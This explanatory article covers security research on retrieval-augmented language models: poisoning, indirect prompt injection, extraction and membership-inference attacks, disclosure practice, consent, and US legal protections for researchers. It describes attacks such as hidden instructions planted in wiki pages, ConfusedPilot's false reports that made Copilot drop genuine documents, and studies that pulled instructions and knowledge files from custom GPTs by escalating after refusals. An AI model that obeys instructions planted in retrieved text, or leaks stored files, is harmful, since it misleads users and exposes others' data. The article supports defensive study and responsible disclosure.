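# Responsible disclosure in security research on retrieval-augmented language models

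## What is being attacked, and what does responsible disclosure mean?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches relevant text from an external source and gives it to a language model to use in its answer. That source, called the knowledge base, may be a company's files, a mailbox, an encyclopedia or the web. Developers use RAG because a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, and because a model without a source tends to produce plausible but unfounded answers. However, anyone who can write to the knowledge base can influence the answers users receive.

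Responsible disclosure is a practice from software security in which a researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes later. It was developed for programs with a known maker who could repair the faults. A RAG system often has several makers, and some of its faults have no known repair, so researchers who study these systems cannot adopt the practice without changes.

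### How a RAG system answers a question

A company might set up a chat assistant to answer questions from its staff handbook. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the handbook into passages called chunks. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) used chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (words or parts of words), or a few hundred words. They overlapped neighbouring chunks by 64 or 100 tokens in case a cut split a rule. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector database stores these vectors.

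When an employee types "How much parental leave do I get?", the program turns the question into a vector q by the same method and compares it with each chunk's vector d. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|), which reaches 1 when they point the same way. The program keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. If k is 3, these might be the parental-leave rule, the definition of a permanent employee and a paragraph on sick leave. The program pastes all three into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the chunks, and the model generates the answer that permanent staff get sixteen weeks.

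Some systems rank passages by shared keywords instead of vectors, or follow links between related documents, and these choices affect security. Pereira and colleagues tested 432 combinations of settings against a knowledge base that contained planted false passages. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of retrieving a planted one by about nine percentage points. Retrieval through a graph of linked documents lowered it by about seventeen points compared with keyword search. That second result may not hold for other attacks, because the planted passages shared much of their wording with the questions, which made keyword search more likely to retrieve them.

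### Attacks on the handbook assistant

Poisoning means putting false or manipulative text into a knowledge base so that the system retrieves it and answers wrongly. Suppose the assistant also draws on an internal wiki that any employee can edit, and someone adds a page giving parental leave as four weeks. If that page ranks among the three closest passages, and the model uses it instead of the genuine rule, the next person who asks gets the wrong figure, backed by what looks like a proper source.

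In indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The wiki page might contain a line, invisible on screen, telling the assistant to send anyone who asks about leave to an outside form that requests their bank details. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

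In an extraction attack, the attacker instead makes the system reveal the contents of its knowledge base to someone not entitled to see them. If the personnel department has loaded a confidential annex on managers' pay into the same store, a temporary worker with access to the assistant might obtain most of its text by asking repeated questions.

In membership inference, the attacker tries only to learn whether a particular document is in the store. Someone with a leaked draft of a redundancy plan could ask about details found only in the plan and judge from the replies whether the company has stored it. The attacker gets no new text, but the company may have wanted to keep the plan's existence secret.

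Academic research on attacks focuses mainly on poisoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 attack papers by the point at which the attacker first acts. They counted 42 on poisoning the knowledge base, 16 on extracting or inferring its contents, five on tampering with retrieval and one on exploiting text already retrieved. The last figure understates the interest in indirect prompt injection, because planting a document full of instructions counts as poisoning under this rule. The sample is also selective. Of the 552 works on attacks, defences and evaluation that met the survey's criteria, the reviewers kept 132 and added three. The counts reflect what researchers choose to write about, which may differ from what criminals do.

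### The parties a weakness can touch

To the employee the assistant is one product. Six parties may have a hand in it, and each controls something different.

| Party | Part in the handbook assistant | What it could change after a report |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and runs the language model | How readily the model obeys instructions in retrieved text |
| Maker of the retrieval software | Supplies the code that splits, ranks and assembles passages | Filters, default settings, the marking of outside text in the prompt |
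| Maker of the vector database | Stores and searches the vectors | Access checks, separation between customers |
| Deployer | Connects the handbook and wiki, and decides who may ask | Which documents go in, who can edit them, who can query them |
| Host of the source text | Runs the wiki, or a public site if the assistant reads one | Removal or correction of planted text |
| End user | Asks, and acts on the answer | Little, beyond checking the source |

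*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) provides the usual vocabulary for such cases. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which produced the guide, has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. The guide names five main roles: the finder of a weakness, the reporter who passes it on, the vendor who makes the product, the deployer who must install the fix, and a coordinator who helps the others when needed. One organisation can fill several roles, as a cloud company does when it both makes and operates a service.

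In the handbook case, the model provider, the software maker and the database maker are all vendors, and an outside researcher may not know which of them is responsible for the flaw. Other companies' products may also have the same flaw. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that a person who spots a problem in one AI system does not usually check whether other vendors share it. Reports of AI flaws often reach only one vendor.

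### Three policies on who learns of a weakness

Under non-disclosure, the finder permanently keeps the weakness from the public. Supporters argue that attackers are less likely to use a weakness they haven't been told about. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also mentions vendors' concerns about trade secrets and bad press. In a milder form, the vendor fixes the weakness and tells only its own customers, which is hard to do for open-source software because its developers seldom know who uses it. Nobody can say how well secrecy works, since the cases are hidden by definition. The most obvious defect is that vendors can choose to do nothing about the weakness. Even so, most bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reports) leave publication up to the organisation, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy from the disclose.io project.

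Full disclosure is the opposite policy, in which the finder publishes everything, often with working demonstration code, and gives the vendor little or no warning. Its supporters argue that users have a right to know what they are running and can then defend themselves or buy something else. Publication also lets other researchers check the finding and puts public pressure on the vendor to hurry. But it exposes users who can do nothing until a fix arrives, because attackers can start at once.

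Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later, on an agreed or announced date. The argument for CVD is that the vendor is usually best able to fix the weakness, so a head start shortens the period in which attackers know about it and users have no remedy. Setting a date addresses the complaint that vendors delay acting on reports. A finder can also publish only some of the details, enough for users to protect themselves, and withhold the demonstration code.

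Much of the disagreement over these policies is about the facts of the case. Waiting does users little harm if a hostile party is unlikely to find the same fault soon and the vendor is working on it. Otherwise, secrecy mostly protects the vendor's reputation. Estimates of how quickly faults are rediscovered have changed recently, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported that Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter waits in November 2026 for that reason.

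### Why "coordinated" replaced "responsible"

For years vendors called their preferred policy "responsible disclosure". Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, gave the usual vendor definition in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), which was that the finder tells only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. Under that definition, a researcher who published after a year of silence from the vendor had acted irresponsibly. Directions on Microsoft's *Disclosure Philosophy Rethought* (2010), an analyst's report on Microsoft's change in disclosure philosophy, similarly argued that the word "responsible" implied that every other kind of disclosure was irresponsible.

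Moussouris called the term "responsible" subjective and proposed "coordinated" as a plain description of the work. According to Microsoft's *Listening on all ports*, the committee drafting an international standard had already struck "Responsible" from its title in April 2010. Microsoft's proposal also made a modest change in substance by allowing the parties to publish details before a patch existed if attacks were under way, a condition outsiders could observe. Microsoft was a vendor with an interest in the outcome, and its version still treated the day the vendor released the update as the ideal time to publish.

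Official bodies have since adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The US agencies CISA and NSA, with their Japanese and Dutch counterparts, used it in their guidance for software makers, which CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* summarises. People still say "responsible" in ordinary speech. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*, written for people who find faults in open-source projects, recommends the coordinated model and in the same passage calls for defects to be "responsibly reported".

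### An ordinary case, from report to publication

Suppose a researcher runs her own copy of a document-sharing program and notices that changing a number in the web address opens another user's file. The program doesn't check who is requesting the file. One company wrote the code, and adding a few lines will fix it.

The international standard for handling such a report is ISO/IEC 29147, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024 and has since marked for revision. It covers how vendors receive reports and publish remedies. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work in between, such as investigating the report and testing the repair. Both standards address vendors and do not bind researchers. The American edition of ISO/IEC 29147, INCITS's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure*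 (2019), defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions in a product or service that violate "an implicit or explicit security policy". The file-sharing fault meets this definition because it violates at least an implicit policy that users should not read one another's files.

The researcher looks for the vendor's disclosure policy. Under the standard, the only specific item the policy must contain is a preferred means of contact. A statement of scope is recommended and a disclosure timeline is optional, so she may have to propose a date herself. She sends a description of the fault and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the fault on its own machines and ranks it against other work. Its engineers write and test a patch, and she may check that it fixes the fault. Both sides keep the details private during this period, which is called the embargo. If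 the vendor never answers, she can take the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. According to the CERT/CC guide, evidence that attackers are already using the fault is a strong reason to publish sooner.

Before publication, the fault gets a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one specific vulnerability, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. CVE Numbering Authorities assign these numbers, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. A vendor that is not an authority can apply to MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the authority of last resort. The finder can also apply to MITRE if the vendor refuses to apply or cannot be reached, and finders sometimes obtain a number before they go public.

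On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch and an advisory. The standard lists what an advisory contains, including the identifier, the affected products, the impact and severity, the remedy and credit to the finder. The researcher may publish her own account alongside it. The CERT/CC guide adds a deployment phase, because users stay exposed until somebody installs the patch. The vendor of a web service installs it for everyone at once, but a program on customers' own machines may go unpatched for months.

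Neither document claims to fit every case. The standard's introduction rules out a single fixed process for all disclosures, and the guide describes itself as a summary of experience, without authority to say how things should be done.

### Where RAG departs from the pattern

The sequence above depends on a repair, and some RAG weaknesses may not have one. David C compares indirect prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives one stream of tokens and predicts the next, with no built-in division between its instructions and the text it has retrieved. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and that developers should instead limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.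 A vendor can therefore accept a report, improve its product and still have the weakness when the embargo ends. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in AI would mean, and vendors and researchers dispute whether some of these weaknesses are vulnerabilities.

The harmful input is also ordinary text. In the file-sharing case, the researcher could show the vendor a request that the program should clearly have refused, but the false wiki page about parental leave is a grammatical paragraph in the right place, so a filter has little to detect. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Xu and colleagues found that defences applied during or after retrieval often rely on planted text looking abnormal, while much of the newer poisoning work produces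 fluent text that fits its surroundings. Only four of the 56 defence papers in their sample focus mainly on protecting the knowledge base itself, while 42 attack papers target it.

Pereira and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the retriever, the number of passages, the documents and the model that wrote the answer, which also makes a report harder to confirm. A vendor might test a reported passage on its default settings, see nothing wrong and close the case, while a deployer with different settings remains exposed.

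The source may also belong to a third party. If the handbook assistant reads a public website on employment law, an attacker may plant the text there. Only the site's owner can take it down, but the owner is not one of the company's vendors and may never have heard of the assistant. The company can protect its own staff by having the assistant stop reading the site, but this doesn't protect staff at other companies whose assistants still read it.

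CERT/CC faced a comparable problem with image classifiers and similar programs. It published a note warning that deliberately altered inputs can cause errors in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. According to the guide, the inventors of the method had not deployed the affected systems, and another paper from them would fix nothing. The right people to tell were the developers who had used the method, but CERT/CC had no list of them and no easy way to find out which products contained these classifiers.

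## Which systems may a researcher attack, and who has to agree?

A researcher who wants to know whether the handbook assistant leaks its annex on managers' pay can build a copy of the assistant, or build most of it and rent the language model. She can also subscribe to the commercial product, question an assistant that somebody else has published, or search the internet for an unprotected handbook database. The later options reveal more about systems in real use, but they also affect more people who haven't agreed to the test.

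| Target | Whose data and service the test touches | Whose permission may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A system the researcher built, with a model on her own machine | Her own, plus any text she copied | Nobody's, apart from licences on the model and the text |
| A local knowledge base joined to a hosted commercial model | Her documents and the model provider's service | The provider's, if its terms forbid hostile prompts |
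| Her own account or company tenant in a commercial product | Documents in the tenant and the vendor's live service | The vendor's, and her employer's if colleagues use the tenant |
| An application built by someone else | The builder's instructions and files, and the platform's service | The builder's as well as the platform's |
| An exposed database found by scanning | An unknown owner's records and the people in them | Everyone's |

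A researcher may attack a system without anyone's consent if she built it and filled it with an invented company handbook. If she loads her employer's real handbook instead, the employer has to agree, because she owns the software but not the documents.

When a researcher runs the retriever on her own machine but uses a hosted model, each question goes to the provider with the passages that match it. A poisoned passage in her own store can't mislead the provider's other customers, but the provider's terms may forbid sending hostile inputs to its model. Any confidential text in the passages also leaves her control.

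Large office products give each customer a tenant, a separate area for its users and files inside a service that many customers share. A test in the researcher's own tenant should stay there. But if her colleagues work in the same tenant, their AI assistants could retrieve the documents she plants, so whoever administers the tenant has to agree to the test. She can avoid this problem by paying for a new tenant and filling it with fictional users.

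If someone other than the vendor built an application, the vendor may have no right to consent to an attack on the builder's behalf. The builder wrote the application's instructions and chose its files, which may contain text licensed from others.

Exposed databases are the hardest targets to justify. An operator who mistakenly leaves a database without a password hasn't given researchers permission to access it. The researcher often can't identify the operator without reading some of the records, so she can't ask permission first. She can note that the database accepts queries without a password and stop before opening any documents. Adding a test passage would be worse than reading documents, because the operator's users might receive the passage in an answer.

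### ConfusedPilot and the unidentified tenant

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked the live version of Copilot for Microsoft 365, a commercial assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files. They filled a drive in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, with files generated from HotpotQA, a public question-and-answer dataset. Their examples feature an invented manufacturer and its sales staff.

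In the examples, the saleswoman shares a false sales report. The false report alone achieved little, because Copilot presented the genuine figures beside it. When the researchers added instructions to the false report, Copilot left the genuine one out of its answer to the director. The attack took 74 seconds to change the answer with 100 genuine documents and one false one, and 406 seconds with 500 genuine and 50 false. Copilot kept using a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. These delays depend on how often Microsoft's service re-indexes files. A home-built copy could not have reproduced them, so the team had a good reason to use the real product.

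RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe a controlled experiment with three users in a shared workspace. The body of the paper doesn't say who owned the tenant or include a statement on ethics, consent or disclosure. The fictional staff and generated files suggest that the team set the workspace aside for the tests. If so, the exposed documents were the team's own, and only Microsoft's permission was in question. But the researchers work at the University of Texas at Austin and a security company, Symmetry Systems. If they used either employer's tenant, its administrator should have agreed, and they needed to keep the false reports away from colleagues' assistants. Stating who owned the tenant would have let readers judge whether these precautions were necessary.

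### Two studies of other people's GPTs

OpenAI lets people make their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions, uploading knowledge files and connecting tools. Builders can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store for others to use. Two academic teams attacked published GPTs in studies that appeared in May and December 2025.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, May 2025) began with a list of 349,000 GPTs. The team drew a random 5% and found 14,904 of them still accessible. A script then opened GPTs in a browser and sent prepared prompts for seven kinds of attack, including requests for the builder's instructions, phishing emails and malicious code. The paper gives 14,904 as the number analysed, but the results by category add up to 4,648, because the team counted only 200 GPTs from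 each of two catch-all categories. Of those counted, 4,318 (92.9%) revealed their instructions.

The team did not try to obtain knowledge files, but the instructions are also the builder's work, and the team warns that an attacker could use them to clone a GPT. The main text has no statement on consent or on notifying the builders or OpenAI. It links to a public repository with the scripts and evaluation data. If those data identify individual GPTs, attackers can look up which ones failed.

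The December study, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025), covered far fewer GPTs but took more from them. The team sent 96 top-ranked GPTs a simple request for their instructions, and 77 complied. It then tried 12 stronger techniques on the 19 that had refused, and the best one worked on 16. Only five of the GPTs had knowledge files, 24 in all, with 17 in a single GPT. The team reports a 100% success rate in obtaining the files' contents.

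That figure comes from five GPTs, so it is weak evidence about the whole store. Wu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful when the GPT produced the content they had asked for, which doesn't prove that they extracted every file in full. To check accuracy, they reconstructed some GPTs from the extracted material, attacked the reconstructions and compared the output with what they had put in. They also used reconstructed GPTs to test protective wording.

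The paper's ethics section describes the GPT Store as a publicly accessible and controlled environment, and states that the experiments harmed neither the store nor other users. The team kept no "disallowed content", used sensitive outputs only for evaluation, and sanitised or shortened what it printed. The section doesn't mention whether the builders consented or were notified. It also doesn't make clear what happened to the 24 files, because "disallowed content" may refer only to material like the violent images produced in the study's other tests. The paper names two of the five GPTs and illustrates the attack with a named file from one of them.

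One argument for these studies is that the builders had published their GPTs for strangers to question. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that users can download a GPT's knowledge files when its code-running feature is switched on, so a builder who knew this and left the feature on had arguably accepted the risk. But many builders may not have known. Some had also written protective text into their GPTs' instructions, and Wu and colleagues studied this text when they designed their own defences. When one of those GPTs refused, the team had evidence that the builder objected, and then tried stronger attacks.

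The size of each study also matters, because a researcher can contact five builders individually, but writing to thousands is impractical without OpenAI's help. A researcher who only wants to show how extraction works can use GPTs she has built herself. Measuring how many published GPTs leak requires other people's GPTs, but a script can discard the text and record only whether each one started to reveal its instructions.

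### Would OpenAI's permission cover the builders?

OpenAI can permit hostile prompts, automated traffic and breaches of its own terms. Its disclosure page invites outsiders to report flaws in "our systems". The weakness that lets a GPT reveal a file may well lie in those systems, but the file belongs to the GPT's builder or to whoever licensed it to the builder. OpenAI could consent for the builder only if their agreement gave it that power.

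A platform could get builders' consent in advance through its terms. The terms could allow approved researchers to test published applications, limit what they may keep, and commit the platform to passing on the results. Without such terms, a builder could still object to researchers copying the files, even if the platform had given permission.

### Terms of service

A user who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, and the company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Closing the account is quicker and can end a study overnight. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. They noted that Congress encourages bug bounties and protections for security research, but that AI safety research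 did not yet have the same support. They proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules.

In February 2025, few companies actively protected such research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Many policies discouraged evaluation.

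In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* described how OpenAI and Anthropic handled outside testing. OpenAI commissions work from a network of testers it has vetted and selected, and researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic accepts good-faith testing under its disclosure policy. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists, must not take or delete data, and must coordinate the timing of publication with the company. Anthropic's rule is a useful standard for judging tests on OpenAI's store, although it does not govern them. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a weakness there with 24 knowledge files, but a few lines from one file would have proved it.

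### The US policy on prosecuting researchers

Breaching a contract is not necessarily a crime. The main US federal law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Since May 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research (*9-48.000*, the part of the department's manual on the CFAA). The policy's text had not changed by May 2026.

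Under the Justice Department's policy, good-faith research must have the sole purpose of testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The researcher must also design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer. Extortion disguised as research does not qualify. All federal prosecutors must follow the policy, and must consult the Department's computer-crime specialists before bringing charges.

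Federal prosecutors won't charge someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that the public can join. This should protect a researcher who sends hostile prompts to a hosted model through her own account. She can still face charges if she enters another person's account, and a company can end her authorisation by telling her unambiguously in writing to stop.

Knowledge files are a harder case. Under the Department's policy, prosecutors will charge a person with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration, and not merely a contract, divides the computer into areas. A builder can tell a GPT to keep a file secret, but the model may not obey, and the policy, which predates custom GPTs, doesn't settle whether such an instruction counts as configuration. Prosecutors may, however, use protective technology, even if it failed, as evidence that the defendant knew she had no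 permission. A researcher who works around a GPT's refusal is therefore in a weaker legal position than one who gets the file by asking once.

The same reasoning applies to a database without a password. The missing password makes it harder to prove that the researcher knew she wasn't allowed in, but it gives her no authorisation.

The policy is guidance for prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that it does not affect civil claims under the CFAA or state laws. It also does not bind prosecutors abroad, which matters because Ogundoyin and colleagues work in Australia and Wu and colleagues work in China.

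Some AI research may also fall outside the definition. In April 2024, HackerOne (2024), a company that runs bug bounties for others, asked the Department to cover AI red teaming (adversarial testing) for harms unrelated to security. CyberScoop reported that the Department had given no further guidance by January 2026. Extracting a confidential annex clearly tests security, but the definition may not cover testing whether the handbook assistant gives women and men different advice on leave.

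### The failed request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The government considers exemptions every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends one only if the balance of the evidence shows that the legal conditions are met.

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

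Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. Her reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, had supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reported that the Library of Congress nevertheless accepted Perlmutter's recommendation. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2024, and the next round of decisions is due in 2027.

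The refusal harmed researchers less than it might seem. In December, Alger (2024) reported the Copyright Office's view that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201. If Perlmutter's reasoning is right, an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

Copyright still applies to whatever a researcher extracts. A knowledge file might be the builder's own manual or a book the builder has licensed. A researcher who saves the whole file may infringe the owner's copyright even if she did not bypass any technical controls.

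### HackerOne's safe harbour and its limits

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can make to researchers. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The organisation also agrees to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The promise covers more than conventional security flaws, so it includes some research that the Justice Department's policy may leave out.

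Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in promoting the promise because it sells the programmes that carry it. HackerOne's help page, *Safe Harbor*, explains the conditions. New programmes receive HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but an organisation has to select the AI version separately. Selecting it doesn't change the programme's scope, so an organisation could display the AI badge while its handbook assistant remained off limits. A researcher therefore has to check both the badge and the scope. Once the protection applies to a piece of research, the organisation can't withdraw it retroactively, and it shouldn't decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith.

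The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. An organisation can give up only its own legal claims, so HackerOne's customers promise to support researchers against third parties but can't promise that third parties won't sue.

In its bug-bounty terms, GitHub promises not to pursue researchers for accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, and it treats affected third parties separately. Before GitHub shares details of a report with a third party, it notifies the researcher and obtains that party's commitment not to take legal action against her. It reveals her identity only with her written permission. A platform for RAG applications could seek similar commitments from the people who build them. However, GitHub's procedure begins after the test and gives the third party no say in whether the test takes place.

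Suppose the vendor of the handbook software adopts HackerOne's safe harbour, and a researcher extracts the pay annex from a customer's assistant. The vendor has agreed not to sue, but the customer has not, and may sue over its confidential document. The managers whose salaries are in the annex may have rights under privacy law. If the handbook includes chapters from a commercial guide to employment law, the guide's publisher may object to the copying. The researcher needs the customer's agreement before she starts, but the customer cannot waive the managers' or the publisher's rights. She and the customer would therefore do better to replace the real salaries with invented ones and remove the publisher's chapters before the test.

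## What can a test on a synthetic or copied knowledge base show?

Most researchers who attack RAG systems remove nearly all of the risks of testing by running the retrieval software themselves and filling it with documents they have invented or copied. These isolated tests can show that an attack works and which part of the system lets it through. They are much less reliable for predicting how often the attack would work on a particular company's assistant, because changing the documents or settings can cut a success rate from above 90% to near zero.

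### Why researchers stay off live systems

If a researcher plants a false rule about employee leave in an assistant that other people use, an employee may act on it before the researcher removes it. If the researcher extracts a stranger's files, deleting her copy later doesn't undo the exposure. Neither can happen on a system with no other users and no private documents.

*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Gürsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested an extraction attack on five systems of this kind. The researchers ran the language models on their own machines, filled each store with 1,000 passages from public datasets, and avoided commercial systems, live interfaces and private data. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used public data and attacked no commercial RAG product, but one of its three models was GPT-4o, so part of the test depended on OpenAI's service.

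Isolation also makes the results easier to measure. A researcher testing her own system knows the correct answers and can see which passages the retriever returned. If an attack fails, she can tell whether the system never retrieved the planted text or the model didn't use it. Coşğun and colleagues could report that they had recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of each store only because they knew what was in it. An outside attacker sees the answers but doesn't know how many passages are left to recover.

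Other researchers can repeat an isolated test by loading the same documents and settings, whereas a vendor may change a live product at any time. To isolate an assistant that searches the web, researchers can give it a mock search interface that returns only pages they have chosen.

### Synthetic text, copied text and canaries

A synthetic knowledge base contains only invented documents, such as the handbook of a company that doesn't exist. The researcher knows every correct answer because she wrote it, and the language model being tested can't have learned the text in training. But invented collections tend to be tidier than real ones. Company files include outdated rules, unfinished drafts and several versions of the same table. If a language model wrote the handbook, its passages may also resemble one another more than real ones do.

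A copied knowledge base is the researcher's own copy of real public text. Many poisoning studies use Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages to answer them from. The collection is large, and the questions come with accepted answers. However, the model being tested may have been trained on the same Wikipedia articles. It might therefore reject a planted falsehood about a famous person, but that training would give it no basis for rejecting a false rule about leave at an unfamiliar company.

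Public text can also be personal. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared extraction attacks on four public datasets, including the Enron emails, an archive of real messages from a failed energy company. Extracting the emails from a private copy reveals nothing new, but printing samples in a paper could still embarrass the people who wrote them.

A researcher can measure leakage without using real secrets by planting canaries, which are invented secrets that appear nowhere else. In the handbook test, she might write a pay annex for a fictional manager and give him the payroll code KX-7702-LARCH. If the assistant shows that code to an account without access to the annex, the annex has leaked. The code must be random enough that the model couldn't guess it, and must not match a real person's number or a working password.

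If the researcher puts a different code in each document, the codes that appear in the assistant's answers show which documents leaked. The researcher should also put a code in a document that the test account is allowed to read. If the assistant can't find even that code, its failure to reveal the others may only mean that retrieval is broken.

Instead of using canaries, Coşğun and colleagues compared extracted text with the original passages using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted a passage as recovered if its score exceeded 0.5. This sensibly measures how much of a store an attacker can rebuild, but a passage could count as recovered with the salary figure missing. A canary test can miss a leak because the assistant might paraphrase the whole annex and leave out the code. A researcher who wants to know about both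 kinds of leak needs both measures.

### PoisonedRAG and the usual poisoning experiment

A poisoning experiment begins with a list of target questions. For each one, the researcher records the correct answer and chooses a wrong answer that the attacker wants. She checks that the system doesn't already give the wrong answer, inserts a fixed number of false texts, and asks again. The main measure is the attack success rate:

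attack success rate = target questions answered as the attacker wants / all target questions

To interpret this figure, a reader also needs the size of the collection, the number of texts inserted for each question, and k, the number of passages retrieved.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), the usual reference point, describes its attack as the first to corrupt a RAG system's knowledge base. The attack inserted five false texts per target question into the Natural Questions store and obtained the wrong answer 97% of the time, without access to the retriever's internal workings. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) puts the attack's success rate on standard question sets at 90%. Later attacks in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) use only one text per question.

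The 97% figure has been hard to reproduce. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the original code on Natural Questions and got 62%. They used 100 target questions, so chance might account for only about ten points of the 35-point difference. The original experiment used PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

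The false texts explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues had used a small, cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to write them. When they switched to GPT-4.1 and kept everything else the same, success rose to 84%. The system had retrieved the planted texts reliably in both cases, so the stronger model had probably written more persuasive ones. The team estimated that the attack on this question set cost about $10 with the small model and $96 with GPT-4.1. An attacker interested in a single company could easily afford the better model, so the 62% may understate the danger.

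### Five texts among a thousand or a million

Five texts inserted into one of the 1,000-passage stores that Coşğun and colleagues used would make up about 0.5% of it, but only 0.0005% of a store of a million passages. This does not necessarily make the attacker's task a thousand times harder in the larger store, since *PoisonedRAG* succeeded with an even smaller share, about 0.0002% per question.

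A retriever that keeps the k closest passages returns a planted text if fewer than k others score higher. Suppose the handbook assistant retrieves three passages and someone has planted a false page on parental leave. Adding the company's product catalogue to the store would barely affect the attack, because no catalogue page resembles a question about leave. Adding three genuine pages that match the question more closely would push the false page out. A larger store is more likely to contain such pages, but its size alone doesn't determine the result.

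Song and colleagues altered a single document in a collection of more than 8.8 million, replacing a few words with near-synonyms. With one of their models, the document reached the top three for 65% of factual questions, and the model then gave the wrong answer in 69% of those cases, so the attack succeeded on 45% of questions overall. A defence can lower that rate by keeping the altered document out of the top three or by making the model less likely to rely on it.

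A test's result also depends on the questions used. In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) inserted five texts among millions and reached almost 100% success, but only when the user's question contained the same emoticon as the planted texts. With ordinary questions, the system never retrieved them. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how many users would be affected, because that depends on how many of them type that emoticon.

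For extraction, the size of the store matters much more, because each query can return only k passages. In two of their tests, Coşğun and colleagues sent up to 1,000 queries to systems that retrieved ten passages per query. This allowed up to 10,000 retrievals from a store of 1,000 passages, and they recovered 92.1% of the passages in one test and 96.9% in the other. The same number of queries could reach at most 1% of a store of a million passages. The percentages would be much lower for a large company's store, but 10,000 leaked passages could still do serious damage.

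### Adding more correct answers

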